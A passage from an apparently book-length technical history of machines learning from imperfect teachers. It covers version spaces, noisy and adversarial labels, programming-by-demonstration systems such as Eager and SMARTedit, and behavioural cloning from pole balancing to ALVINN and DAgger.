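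VanLehn built these conditions into a program called Sierra, which learned from the examples in a textbook and predicted the mistakes that pupils would make. In 365 − 109, for example, a pupil has to borrow from the 6 in the tens column, but some pupils always borrow from the leftmost column and get 166 rather than 256. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn (1985) traced this mistake to textbooks whose examples are correct but misleading, because they introduce borrowing only with two-column problems such as 65 − 19. In those problems, the tens column is both the next column to the left and the leftmost column. Pupils remember both descriptions and get stuck when no column in a three-column problem fits both. Some then drop "next to the left" and borrow from the wrong place, some drop "leftmost" and get the right answer, and others skip that step. One pupil did all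 three in a single test, so behaviour that looked erratic had a stable cause.

VanLehn compared Sierra's predictions with the work of 147 pupils. The pupils made 79 different systematic errors, and Sierra predicted 22 of them, or 28%. It also predicted three errors that experienced teachers considered implausible. Looser versions of the theory predicted up to 85% of the errors, but also more implausible ones. VanLehn pointed out that some pupils might have learned from other textbooks. He acknowledged that we can't tell from such totals whether any single assumption, such as one branch per lesson, is right.

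VanLehn (1988), in *Felicity Conditions for Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, later tested that assumption directly with 15 children who were learning to multiply by numbers such as 50 and numbers such as 45, which call for different methods. Eight children learned one method per lesson, and seven learned both in the same lesson. During training, mistakes and requests for help made up 9% of the opportunities for them with one method per lesson and 11% with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

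The children then tried problems such as 123 × 406, which combine both methods. Those who had learned one method per lesson mixed the methods up 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. The one-method-per-lesson group had probably got through practice by repeating whatever had worked on the previous problem, without learning when to use each method. The experiment was small, and each child had a private tutor who corrected mistakes at once and announced anything new, so the convention may still matter in a classroom. But the results suggest that orderly lessons can leave out a contrast the learner needs, as the two-column subtraction problems did.

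### Keeping every hypothesis that fits

Sierra used a **version space**, the set of all hypotheses consistent with every example so far, whereas Winston's program stored a single model of each concept. Tom Mitchell had introduced the method in his 1978 thesis at Stanford. Each new example removes the hypotheses that disagree with it, until ideally only one is left.

Suppose a teacher shows objects that are large or small, red or blue, and balls or bricks. For each attribute, a hypothesis either requires one of the two values or accepts both, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses. The teacher has in mind red objects of any size and shape. The table shows how many hypotheses remain after each example, both when all the labels are right and when the teacher wrongly answers "no" for the small red ball.

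| Object | Correct label | Survivors, all labels right | Survivors, one label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red ball | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Small red ball | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Large blue ball | No | 2 | 2 |
| Large red brick | Yes | 1 ("red") | 1 ("large and red") |
| Small red brick | Yes | 1 ("red") | 0 |

The large red ball rules out every hypothesis that requires an object to be small, blue or a brick, leaving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses. With the correct label, the small red ball then removes the four that require a large object. The blue ball removes the two that accept it, and the large brick removes the one that requires a ball.

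With the wrong label, the small red ball removes the other four hypotheses, including the correct one. The program then narrows down the rest and settles on "large and red" after four examples. There is no sign of a problem until the small red brick eliminates the last hypothesis. An empty version space can mean that a label is wrong, without showing which one, or that the teacher's concept isn't among the hypotheses.

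A real problem has far too many hypotheses to list, so the program stores only the two boundaries of the space. VanLehn (1989), in *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts*, defines them as the set S of the most specific hypotheses that fit the examples and the set G of the most general. After the first two objects, with correct labels, S contains "red ball" and G contains "anything". A positive example can make S more general, and a negative one can make G more specific. Updating the boundaries can be slow when concepts involve relations between objects. Sierra sometimes needed 30 hours to process a few negative examples, until VanLehn and a colleague found an algorithm that did it in a minute or two.

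The method relies less on the teacher's skill than Winston's did. An example removes the same hypotheses whether it comes early or late, so the order doesn't affect the result. A negative example can differ from the positive ones in several ways, because the program keeps every possible explanation until later examples rule it out. LEX, a program by Mitchell and colleagues, used the method to learn when to apply each technique for solving integrals. Later tools for ordinary computer users also used version spaces.

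The method still needs every label to be right, because a hypothesis never returns once an example has removed it. Porter sees an advantage in not having to store old examples, but without them the program can't go back and look for the one with the wrong label.

Mitchell proposed fixing this by keeping several version spaces at once. One holds the hypotheses that agree with every example, the next holds those that agree with all but one, and so on. If the strictest space becomes empty, the program falls back on the next. In the example above, the correct hypothesis "red" is still available because it disagrees with just one of the five labels, but the same is true of "large and red", "red brick" and "brick". The program needs more examples to choose between the four, and some of the new labels may be wrong too. If a teacher makes mistakes at a steady rate, the total will eventually exceed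 any fixed number the program allows for.

### Random errors

The obvious alternative to removing hypotheses is to count how often each one disagrees with the teacher. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many examples this takes. They illustrated the problem with a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. The official sometimes gets the facts wrong, because a search misses hidden goods or someone has planted goods on an innocent traveller.

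If all labels are correct, the learner can choose any rule that fits every example. Let N be the number of possible rules, ε the share of future cases that the learner may get wrong, and δ the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse rule. Then this number of randomly drawn examples is enough:

m = (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

With the 27 hypotheses above, an error of at most 10% and a risk of 5%, this comes to 63 examples. But a single wrong label can mean that no rule fits all the examples.

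Now suppose that the teacher gives the wrong label with probability η, independently each time. Even the correct rule disagrees with the teacher in a share η of cases. A rule that is wrong about a share d of cases disagrees with the teacher when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong:

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule therefore has the lowest expected disagreement as long as η is less than one half, but its lead shrinks as noise increases. With 10% noise, a rule that is wrong in a tenth of cases disagrees with the teacher 18% of the time and the correct rule 10% of the time. With 40% noise, the figures are 42% and 40%. At 50%, the labels are random and the lead disappears.

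The learner needs enough examples to make sure that chance doesn't hide the difference. The random variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap half as large takes four times as many. Angluin and Laird's proof gives

m = 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N/δ)

where η can be any upper limit on the noise rate that is below one half. An increase in noise from 10% to 40% reduces 1 − 2η from 0.8 to 0.2, so the number of examples grows by a factor of 16. In the example with 27 hypotheses it rises from about 2,200 to about 35,000. These numbers are sufficient, but not always necessary. The formula is also looser than the one for perfect labels, and would ask for about 1,400 examples even without noise.

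So a teacher who is wrong 40% of the time can still teach a concept accurately. The same principle later helped programs that averaged over many untidy demonstrations. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, but they gave an efficient method for one important class of rules. A teacher who admits to not knowing causes less trouble than one who answers wrongly. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* shows that a program can learn a certain kind of logical formula efficiently even if the teacher fails to answer a fixed fraction of its questions, as long as that fraction is less than one.

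### Errors with a pattern

Angluin and Laird's result depends on the errors being independent. Kearns and Li dropped this assumption in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. They had in mind faulty equipment and "an occasionally faulty teacher", whose mistakes could take any form, so they analysed the worst case. In their model, an adversary knows the correct concept and the learner's internal state, and with a certain probability it replaces an example with anything it likes.

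For a wide range of problems, no learner can then succeed if the fraction of wrong examples is as high as the error rate the learner is allowed. Suppose the correct concept is "red", a tenth of the objects a teacher shows are small and red, and the learner has to get its error below 10%. Out of every 110 examples, 100 are correct, and 10 of those are small red objects labeled "yes". The adversary uses the other 10 to show small red objects labeled "no", so the learner sees equal numbers of both.

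If the correct concept had been "large and red", small red objects would have been labeled "no" in the honest examples, and the adversary could have labeled them "yes" equally often. The learner would have received the same mixture, so no number of examples would let it tell the two situations apart. Whichever concept it chooses will be wrong about a tenth of the objects in one of them. The adversary needed an error rate of only 10 in 110, or 9.1%. In general, the limit is ε/(1 + ε), slightly below the permitted error ε.

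With random noise at the same rate, small red objects would have had the correct label about 91% of the time, and the learner could easily have learned the concept. The adversary did more damage with the same number of errors by concentrating them where the two hypotheses differ. Kearns and Li also found that, for certain classes of concept, a learner can tolerate more such errors if it sees both positive and negative examples than if it sees only one kind.

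Few teachers deceive on purpose, but a habit can concentrate errors in the same way. A teacher who never notices that small red objects belong to the concept will label every one of them "no", and the labels will then fit "large and red" perfectly. A version space converges on that wrong hypothesis without ever becoming empty, and choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements leads to the same hypothesis.

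## Programming by demonstration and the untidy demonstrator

A learner can cope with a teacher's random mistakes if it sees enough examples, but someone who wants a computer to take over a boring editing job won't do the job thousands of times first. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001) found in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* that users of their text editor did not want to demonstrate a task more than once or twice.

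Their editor used **programming by demonstration**, in which a user creates a program by performing a task while the computer records and generalises the steps. Researchers hoped this would let people automate repetitive work without learning to program. Winston's teacher chose each example for what it would teach, but someone demonstrating an editing task is often just trying to get it done. They overshoot and come back, mistype a word, stop to fix something else, or do the steps in a different order the second time.

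### Recording a worked example

David Canfield Smith introduced programming by demonstration in Pygmalion, a system he completed in 1975. Programmers worked out an example on the screen, and Pygmalion recorded what they did. *Pygmalion* illustrates this with the factorial of a number, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to it. The user picks a number such as 6 and tests whether it equals 1. It doesn't, so the user demonstrates that case by subtracting 1 and asking for the factorial of the result. Pygmalion then repeats these steps for 5, 4, 3 and 2. When it reaches 1, it has no instructions, so it asks the user, who types in the answer, 1. The user multiplies this by 2 to get the factorial of 2, and Pygmalion then works back up to the factorial of 6 by itself.

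Users demonstrating the factorial of 6 can see that 6 is not 1. They test whether it is only because the program will later have to handle other numbers, and Smith admitted that this takes the foresight of an experienced programmer. He also called choosing good examples an art, and Pygmalion did not help users choose them. The system made no inferences, so it could not make up for a poor demonstration. If users changed a step, they had to demonstrate the rest of that branch again. Pygmalion could compute the factorial of 3, but it ran out of memory on the factorial of 4.

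Many applications include macro recorders, which replay a user's exact keystrokes. A macro recorder can't number a shopping list, because it would type "1." in front of every item. To number the list, a program has to infer from the first item or two that the number goes up each time. It therefore has to determine which differences between repetitions are part of the pattern and which are accidents.

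### Making demonstrations tidier

One way to reduce the accidents is to guide the user. David Maulsby and Ian Witten at the University of Calgary tried this in Metamouse, which learned repetitive tasks in a drawing program. In *Teaching a Mouse How to Draw* (1989), they complained of the "extraneous activity" in natural demonstrations and set out to control it through interaction. They borrowed VanLehn's idea of felicity conditions, the conventions a learner assumes its teacher follows. Users should give correct examples, show all their work, draw any relationship they normally judge by eye, and leave out irrelevant actions.

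VanLehn had assumed that teachers already follow such conventions. Metamouse's users had no training, so the program prompted them. They taught a cartoon turtle called Basil, which could sense only what the object in its grasp was touching. To space boxes evenly, for example, a user had to draw a short line as a spacer. If Metamouse found no touching objects to explain a move, it reminded the user that Basil was short-sighted and asked for a construction. It also began predicting as soon as the user repeated one action. Maulsby and Witten explain in *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration* that this let users catch a wrong inference early and gave them fewer chances to vary their method by accident. Users could also choose a menu command that made the program ignore them for a while, so that they could try something out or repair the drawing.

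Coincidences could still end up in the task Metamouse learned. In one example, a user sorts the bars of a chart by height and drags a horizontal line up until it meets the top of the shortest bar. The line also crosses the taller bars, and one of them happens to be exactly twice as high as the shortest, so the line meets the midpoints of its sides. Metamouse's rules gave contact with a midpoint as much weight as contact with the top of the shortest bar, so it included both. It marked each contact its rules classed as important with a black tack, and the user could click on a tack to overrule it.

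Maulsby and Witten tested Metamouse on three programmers, three geologists and a graphic designer, but ended the trials early because the need for improvements was already overwhelming. Most users soon understood that they had to draw lines to show alignment. But only one used a moving line to select objects in order, as the manual showed, and nobody believed that Basil knew about height.

Many failures came from sensible demonstrations. In one task, users had to line up the boxes in an organisation chart and reconnect the lines between them. Most people handled such tasks by doing all the boxes and then all the lines, but Metamouse could learn only to finish one box and its line before starting the next. It also could not start a loop with an object it had already touched. One user, following the instruction to make relationships visible, drew a wedge to guide the boxes, but its line passed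 through most of them and this stopped Metamouse from learning the task. The users made no teaching errors in these demonstrations, since every step served their goal, but Metamouse's assumptions about how people organise their work were too narrow.

### Ignoring differences that don't matter

Allen Cypher at Apple took the opposite approach in Eager, which he presented in 1991. Eager ran in the background while people used HyperCard, an application that stored information on stacks of virtual cards. It asked users no questions, and they did not have to tell it when a demonstration began.

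Suppose a user is making a numbered list of the subjects of a stack of messages. After each action, Eager searches the user's earlier actions for a similar one, meaning the same kind of command applied to objects that fit a sequence. When the user copies the second message's subject, Eager finds the earlier action of copying the first message's subject. It treats everything between these two actions as one round of a loop, and compares each further action with its counterpart in that round. It matches typing "2." with typing "1.", and pasting with pasting. Once every pair fits a pattern, an icon appears and Eager highlights in green what it predicts the user will select next. If the user selects something else, Eager revises its program. The user can click the icon to have Eager finish the list.

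Cypher, in *Eager*, describes several ways the program allowed for untidiness. It recognised 50, 72 and 91 as the sequence 50, 70, 90 with a tolerance of two, which mattered when people placed buttons on the screen by hand. For moves between cards, Eager considered only where the user ended up or how many cards they had moved, so going past the right card and then back made no difference. If a user selected one piece of text and then another, Eager dropped the earlier selection from its records.

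Seven people each did three tasks with Eager running, without knowing it was there. They performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, although people used different strategies and some changed their method partway through. One user clicked through the cards one by one to reach the end of the stack, and later switched to a command that jumped straight there. The result shows that Eager tolerated untidy demonstrations, but not that it could handle incorrect ones, because it leaves out the four tasks that people got wrong.

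If even one action did not match its counterpart, Eager detected no repetitive task. It would probably have missed the loop if a user had stopped during the second round to correct something on an unrelated card. Cypher recognised that a mismatch might instead mean that some cases needed different treatment, but allowing for this would have made patterns much harder to find.

SMARTedit, the text editor built by Lau and colleagues, ignored even more of what users did. It compared the document's state before and after each action, including the text, cursor position and clipboard contents. If a user pressed the arrow key too many times and came back, only the final position counted. If they mistyped a word and corrected it before moving on, SMARTedit learned from the corrected word. This also discarded some useful evidence. Lau and colleagues pointed out that someone who moves the cursor with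 the search command is very likely looking for a particular piece of text, but SMARTedit treated that move like any other.

### Two rules that fit one demonstration

Even a tidy demonstration has many possible explanations. SMARTedit tracked them with version spaces, the sets of hypotheses that still fit every example. Mitchell's original method answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object belongs to a concept, but SMARTedit had to learn functions that turn one state of a document into another, and there are far too many of these to list.

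Lau and colleagues therefore built large version spaces out of small ones, with a method they called **version-space algebra**. A *union* pools different kinds of explanation for the same action. Moving the cursor, for example, may mean going to a certain row and column or to the next occurrence of a word. A *join* combines explanations of different parts, such as the row and the column, or one step of a program and the next. A *transform* adapts a general rule to a particular use, so that "add 1" can become "go to the next row".

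Joins can save a great deal of storage. If there are 1,000 possible rules for the row and 1,000 for the column, they form a million combinations. But if SMARTedit can check the row and column separately, it only has to store the two lists of 1,000.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who wants to delete the comments from the source text of a web page, where every comment begins with the same four-character marker. The user moves the cursor to the start of the first comment, which happens to follow the word "sample", and deletes the comment. SMARTedit now has several rules that fit this cursor movement. The table shows what three of them predict.

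| Rule | First comment | Second comment |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the end of the next "ample" | Correct | Wrong: stops after the word "example" |
| Go to the start of the next comment marker | Correct | Correct |
| Go to row 4, column 21 | Correct | Wrong: returns to the same position |

SMARTedit's designers had noticed that people often search for strings of about five characters, so they had given such strings the highest initial probability. This favored "ample" over the four-character marker, so SMARTedit's first guess for the second comment was the end of "example", with a probability of 36%. The user rejected this and accepted the next guess, the start of the second comment, which had a probability of 26%. SMARTedit treated the accepted guess as another demonstration and removed every rule inconsistent with it, including "ample" and the fixed position. For the third comment, it chose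 the right place with a probability of 93%.

The second demonstration took the user only a few clicks. But SMARTedit also learns from wrong guesses that the user accepts without looking closely, and from slips that the user fails to correct. If someone leaves the cursor one character before the second comment, the correct rule no longer fits and SMARTedit removes it. *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) reports that when no rule was left, SMARTedit made no predictions and the user had to start again. The same thing happened when a user wanted something that SMARTedit could not express, so people who did not understand the algorithm could not tell whether they had made a mistake or asked for the impossible.

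Lau and colleagues had suggested a remedy in the original paper. The program could keep a rule that disagreed with a demonstration but give it a small probability, so that later examples could revive it. SMARTedit did not do this. Even if it had, the user would still have had to give more examples to show which rule was right, as with Mitchell's fallback version spaces.

### Asking the demonstrator

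Maulsby wanted to know what people would say if a program could ask them questions. Metamouse was too large and full of bugs to extend, so he first tested an imaginary program called Turvy. A researcher hidden behind a screen played Turvy, using a second keyboard and mouse connected to the user's computer. Maulsby explains in *The Turvy Experience* that the researchers had worked out in advance what Turvy could infer and which words it would recognise. Turvy could detect punctuation, capital letters and italics, but it had no concept of a surname or a title.

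After a pilot with four people, the main experiment had eight participants: four computer scientists, three secretaries and a psychology student. They taught Turvy five or six ways of reformatting a bibliography, such as putting article titles in quotation marks. The researchers told them that Turvy was not a real system and that it learned by watching, but did not say which commands it understood. The researchers had also deliberately included cases in the data where they expected Turvy to make a mistake and need an explanation.

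One user, Kate, had to teach Turvy to copy the first author's surname from each entry. She demonstrated this on an entry with a single author, whose name came just before a colon. Turvy's rule was to take the word before the first colon, which picked the wrong person when an entry had two authors. After Kate corrected it, Turvy proposed the word before the first comma or colon. Turvy also asked what was different about the surname "van Lehn", which confused Kate. She eventually explained that the two words made up the author's last name, but Turvy could not use this explanation because it had no concept of a name.

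Most people gave one example, let Turvy try the next and corrected it when it went wrong. Some first tried to explain every special case in advance, but learned that it was easier to wait until each one came up. Five of the eight talked to Turvy a lot. The other three, all programmers, worked quietly until Turvy noticed a repetition and offered to take over, and they were more likely to tell it to skip a difficult entry than to explain it. People also found it easy to tell Turvy to ignore their actions while they fixed something, which dealt with irrelevant steps more directly than any of Eager's rules.

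The users gradually adopted Turvy's way of describing things. They still spoke of authors and titles, especially when a difficult case first came up, but they increasingly said things like "the word before a colon", often alongside their own description in the same instruction. They seem to have learned this by listening, since users in the early pilot sessions, where Turvy did not describe what it was looking for, picked up less of its vocabulary. Users also copied its commands, telling it to "do the next one" after hearing it ask if it might do the next one.

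Vague questions worked badly. Users did not know how to answer when Turvy asked what was different about a case, and they were confused when it asked them to point at something important. Turvy did best when it proposed a guess. People then almost always replied with the correct feature, even if Turvy had not mentioned it. By contrast, Samuel's checkers masters had been unable to put their knowledge into words he could use, although what makes a good checkers move is much harder to describe than where a surname ends. A guess can also mislead the teacher. When Turvy asked Kate whether it should look for exactly the word "van", she hesitated and said yes. The rule would have failed on a name beginning with "de", and the researcher had deliberately made Turvy miss the better clue, that the word was in lower case.

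Maulsby cautioned that the group was small and that a person playing a program may use more intelligence than they realise. Participants also said they trusted Turvy to understand speech because they knew it was human. Maulsby and Witten nevertheless used the results to build a real program, Cima, which learned from a few examples, kept users informed and let them influence what it learned (*Teaching agents to learn*, 1997).

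### Users who don't know what the program has learned

Turvy described each new rule aloud the first time it used it. Eager showed users only the next action, in green, so they could check the pattern but not where the program would stop. Cypher gives the example of someone who expects a program to delete all the documents in a folder, but it goes on to delete everything on the disk. Eager therefore stopped at the end of the first stack or similar unit it was working through. Three of the seven people in his study clicked on the icon as soon as it appeared, without waiting to see whether the predictions were right. Yet all seven were uncomfortable about giving up control once Eager took over. In response, Cypher made Eager save a copy of the stack before changing it and added a mode in which it paused for approval before each step.

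By 2008, none of these techniques was widely used, and Lau thought that poor usability was a critical reason. She based this on user studies and informal feedback from three systems she had helped to develop, so it is an experienced designer's judgement and not the result of a controlled comparison. The systems included SMARTedit and Sheepdog. Sheepdog learned how to repair a computer's network settings from several experts' demonstrations. It originally treated everything on the screen as part of the task, so an instant message that popped up partway through could make it fail.

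Sheepdog stored what it had learned as a network of probabilities, and the only way to find out what it would do was to run it. Its intended users, system administrators, worried that it might wipe a client's hard disk. Lau argued that even 99% accuracy is not enough if the remaining 1% can be destructive. Errors also add up over a long task. A program that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail on a 20-step task about 18% of the time if one wrong step spoils the rest.

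Lau's third system, CoScripter, recorded what people did on websites as a list of instructions in ordinary English, which users could read and edit directly. SMARTedit's users, by contrast, had to give more examples to change a rule, and they complained about instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold". But CoScripter sometimes misinterpreted an instruction, went off course and still reported that it had finished successfully. Few users watched closely enough to notice, and the instructions only showed them what the program was supposed to do.

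Lau recommended that such systems detect their own failures and let users correct a rule without retraining or automate only part of a task. She noted that people weigh the effort of teaching and supervising a program against doing the job themselves, and that for short edits they often preferred to work by hand. A later system called Adept made users finish their demonstration before they could edit the resulting procedure. In *How to Serve Soup*, Gervasio, Haines and colleagues (2011) found that people wanted more feedback while Adept was learning, and redesigned it so that users could switch between demonstrating and editing.

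## Behavioural cloning and copies steadier than the original

People can usually list the steps they took to edit a document or repair a network connection, but they often can't say what prompted the many small corrections they make when balancing a pole or landing a plane. **Behavioural cloning** avoids the need for an explanation by recording the person at work and learning a rule that connects each situation to an action. A single flight can contain hundreds of corrections, so a cloning program has far more examples to learn from than SMARTedit had. Some of these programs, called clones, performed more steadily than the people they copied.

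### From a balanced pole to a flight simulator

Much of the early work used a pole hinged to a cart on a short track. The operator pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling, without running off the end of the track. Donaldson (1960), in *Error Decorrelation*, described a machine that learned this task by matching its output to a human operator's. Chambers and Michie (1969) took up the idea in *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task*. Their program, BOXES, worked in a similar way to the matchbox player of noughts and crosses that Michie had built earlier. It divided the possible states of the pole and cart into "boxes". One box might cover every state with the cart left of centre and the pole leaning slightly to the right. For each box, the program added up the person's left and right pushes, and when its own turn came it pushed in the direction with the larger total.

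In 1990 Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie returned to pole balancing with programs that learn **decision trees**. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the pole is leaning more than two degrees to the right, with an action at the end of each branch. The program starts from a log in which each line pairs the readings at one moment with the person's action. It finds the question that best separates the actions, splits the log by the answers, and repeats the process on each part.

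Sammut, Hurst and colleagues applied the method to a flight simulator in *Learning to Fly* (1992). Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, made two turns, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. A flight could contain up to 1,000 control actions, and the logs held about 90,000 in total. The researchers divided the route into seven stages and grew a separate tree for each of four controls (elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps) in every stage, making 28 trees per pilot.

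*Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) explains why the log needed preparation. Pilots take at least a second to respond to something sudden, and they often prepare a response before it is needed. Nobody could tell exactly what a pilot was reacting to, so the researchers paired each action with the state of the plane a fixed time earlier. They then delayed the clone's actions by the same amount.

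The trees could be very simple. One pilot's take-off tree for the elevators, in effect, pulled back on the stick once the plane was moving and levelled it when the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon. Because of the delay, the nose usually ended up at about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot normally reached, even though the number 11 appeared nowhere in the tree.

Unless it is stopped, a tree-growing program keeps adding branches until the tree fits every mistake in the log. Sammut and colleagues therefore **pruned** the trees by removing branches that rested on little evidence. If a pilot pulled back in 17 similar situations and pushed forward in three, a pruned tree groups all 20 together, and the clone pulls back every time. The researchers pruned a little more at each attempt and tested the result in the simulator until the clone could no longer fly, then kept the smallest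 tree that still worked.

They never mixed the three pilots' records, because people fly the same route in different ways. Some hold their height by adjusting the throttle, and others by raising or lowering the nose. Suppose a third of the records show the pilot correcting a loss of height with the throttle, a third with the elevators and a third with the flaps. For each control, two thirds of the records then show the pilot leaving it alone. Trees that follow the majority would leave all three controls alone, and the plane would stay too low, even though every pilot was consistent and made no mistakes. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie cites a review by Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko that covered poles, planes, cranes and a telephone factory. In all four, the best clones came from one person's records.

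### The clean-up effect

Chambers and Michie had already noticed in 1969 that a clone could do better than its teacher. In a passage that Michie quotes, they admitted that copying a person looks rather dull, since the copy seems bound to be no better than the original. But a person's actions vary even in the same situation, and one mistake can bring the pole down. A program that always does what the person usually did makes fewer such mistakes, "the human's errors being 'averaged out'". Michie and colleagues later called this the **clean-up effect**.

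Cloning from many records works like a vote. Suppose there are two possible actions in a situation and the operator picks the right one 70% of the time, independently on each occasion. A clone that copies a single record has a 70% chance of learning the right action. With three records, the majority is right about 78% of the time, and with 25 records about 98%. The clone then makes that choice every time the situation comes up, while the operator still gets it wrong 30% of the time.

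Now suppose the operator picks the wrong action 60% of the time, perhaps because of a mistaken idea about how the cart responds. The majority of 25 records is then right only about 15% of the time, and adding more records lowers that figure. The operator still picks the right action 40% of the time, but a clone that has learned the wrong action never does. Averaging removes random errors but makes systematic ones permanent, as one would expect from Angluin and Laird's analysis of noisy labels.

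The 98% figure is also optimistic because it assumes the records are independent. A pilot whose attention wanders for a few seconds may make several bad corrections in a row, all of which go into the log. Twenty-five records from one flight can therefore contain much less information than one record from each of 25 flights.

The flight clones fitted this explanation. Sammut reports that every pilot's log contained spurious actions caused by inconsistency or lapses of attention, that pruning seemed to remove them, and that the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. In the telephone factory, a clone learned from a human scheduler's decisions over 200 simulated shifts how to assign workers to a production line. On 25 further shifts with random disruptions, it did at least as well as the scheduler.

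*Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) made a stronger claim about an autopilot that Rui Camacho had built for a simulated F-16 fighter out of 72 learned behaviours. The paper reported that the autopilot kept the plane under tighter control than the person it had learned from. Michie and Camacho later acknowledged that this account was potentially misleading by omission, so it is weaker evidence for the clean-up effect than it first appeared.

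More generally, part of the clones' advantage over their teachers may come from selection. Researchers usually grew many trees, tested them on the task and kept the ones that worked, but the teachers had not been selected in this way. Urbančič and Bratko's review found the clean-up effect in all four domains, but Bratko writes in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* that researchers had observed it only "occasionally".

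Steadiness can also hurt performance. Michie describes a version of the pole task in which the player scores mainly by driving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. A program learned a decision tree from many rounds played by an expert. Like the expert, the clone kept the cart near the middle, but it balanced the pole so accurately that the cart hardly moved, and it scored poorly. The expert's small errors and corrections had been moving the cart across the middle, but nothing in the recordings identified those crossings as the goal.

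### Eight students and a pole

Bratko's experiment, published in 1997, compared cloning with asking people to explain what they do. Eight students learned to control a simulated pole and cart without knowing what they were controlling. They saw only four bars, labelled A to D, for the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole. Their only control was a fixed force to the left or right. To succeed, a student had to bring the cart from one side of the track to the middle and hold it there for two seconds. The simulation ran at one eighth of normal speed, and each student had 150 attempts.

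Only two students succeeded. Bratko asked them to turn their skill into a computer program, and they wrote several, typically about 30 lines long. After about a week, none of the programs could do the task. The best one moved the cart to the middle and then dropped the pole as it tried to slow down. Yet a working controller fits on one line. It pushes right if a weighted sum of the four readings is positive and left if it is negative.

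The students blamed two things. Some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably unaware of. They had also paid attention to how long a bar had been moving in one direction, which a program given only the current readings can't determine.

One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later used a learning program to clone his own skill. By then he knew what the system was and could see it as an animation. He recorded two runs, taking special care to demonstrate the skill cleanly, and used the first ten seconds of each. Even these runs contained many small inconsistencies, which the program could handle only with drastic pruning. With suitable settings, it produced several working controllers, most much shorter than the ones he had written by hand.

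The heavily pruned clone that Bratko examined controlled the pole differently from Zalar. Zalar usually pushed in one direction for five to eight time steps before switching. The clone switched about five times as often as he did, which was almost as often as the simulator allowed, and its movements looked more like those of the one-line textbook controller than like his. This difference doesn't matter for keeping a pole upright, but it matters a good deal for finding out what the expert knows, which was Bratko's main interest.

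He therefore tried describing the runs more as a person might see them. He replaced each number with its sign, so that the pole leaned left or right and rotated left or right, and he added the direction of the previous push. The new tree contained a recognisable strategy. While pushing left, Zalar kept pushing left as long as the pole was rotating left. Once it began to swing back, he kept pushing left until it was about upright, or some time before, and then switched.

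The pruned tree didn't use the cart's position, although the task was to bring the cart to the middle. The position had influenced Zalar's pushes so irregularly that pruning removed it as noise. Bratko suspected that Zalar was steering the cart indirectly, by switching slightly earlier on one side than on the other, which makes the pole swing unevenly and the cart drift. Pruning can't distinguish a slip from a subtle part of the skill if both are rare or irregular.

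A teacher can also look inconsistent only because the log leaves out their goals. Bratko points out that an operator pursues one goal for a while and then switches to another, so the same state of the pole can call for different pushes. VanLehn had similarly found that the pupil who seemed to subtract erratically had a stable reason for each mistake.

### What a good driver never demonstrates

Clones were also brittle. Urbančič and Bratko trained volunteers on a simulated container crane, where the operator has to set down a load that swings on a rope. Some clones outperformed their teachers, but they could not handle disturbances or much change in the starting conditions. Sammut traces the same weakness in the flight clones to the logs, which contained few examples of recovery because a pilot flying level in calm air has nothing to correct. In 1994 a student named Arentz showed that random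 disturbances, such as turbulence, fixed much of this, because they kept pushing the pilots off course and the clones learned from the pilots' corrections.

Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University had the same difficulty on real roads. His system ALVINN steered a van with a small neural network that turned a 30-by-32-pixel camera image into a steering direction. It learned in a few minutes by watching a person drive. Pomerleau explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) that a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the network gets no examples of what to do when the van is off-centre. The driver could swerve on purpose and then recover, but would have to do this many times, sometimes in traffic, and the system would have to stop learning during each swerve to avoid learning to swerve too.

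Pomerleau instead altered the pictures. From each camera image, software made 14 more showing the road as it would look if the van were further to one side or pointing in a different direction. It then calculated how the person's steering would have to change to bring the van back. ALVINN learned to follow the road from the driver's own steering, and used the calculated corrections to learn how to recover. This works for a van on a road because the correction is easy to calculate, which is not true of most skills.

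Without such lessons, a small error can grow. The clone drifts slightly off course into a situation that is rare in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how many mistakes this can cause. The table shows the average number of mistakes for a clone that makes a mistake in 1% of the situations its teacher would meet. It compares the worst case, in which the clone never recovers and every later step is also a mistake, with a clone that always recovers at once.

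| Length of task | Recovers at once | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.2 | about 2 |
| 40 steps | 0.4 | about 7 |

Doubling a task's length doubles the number of mistakes made by a clone that recovers from them, but nearly quadruples the number if the clone can't recover. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, until the clone is failing almost throughout.

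Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It has four steps:

1. Train a first clone on the teacher's recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what they would have done in each of those situations.
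4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone and repeat from step 2.

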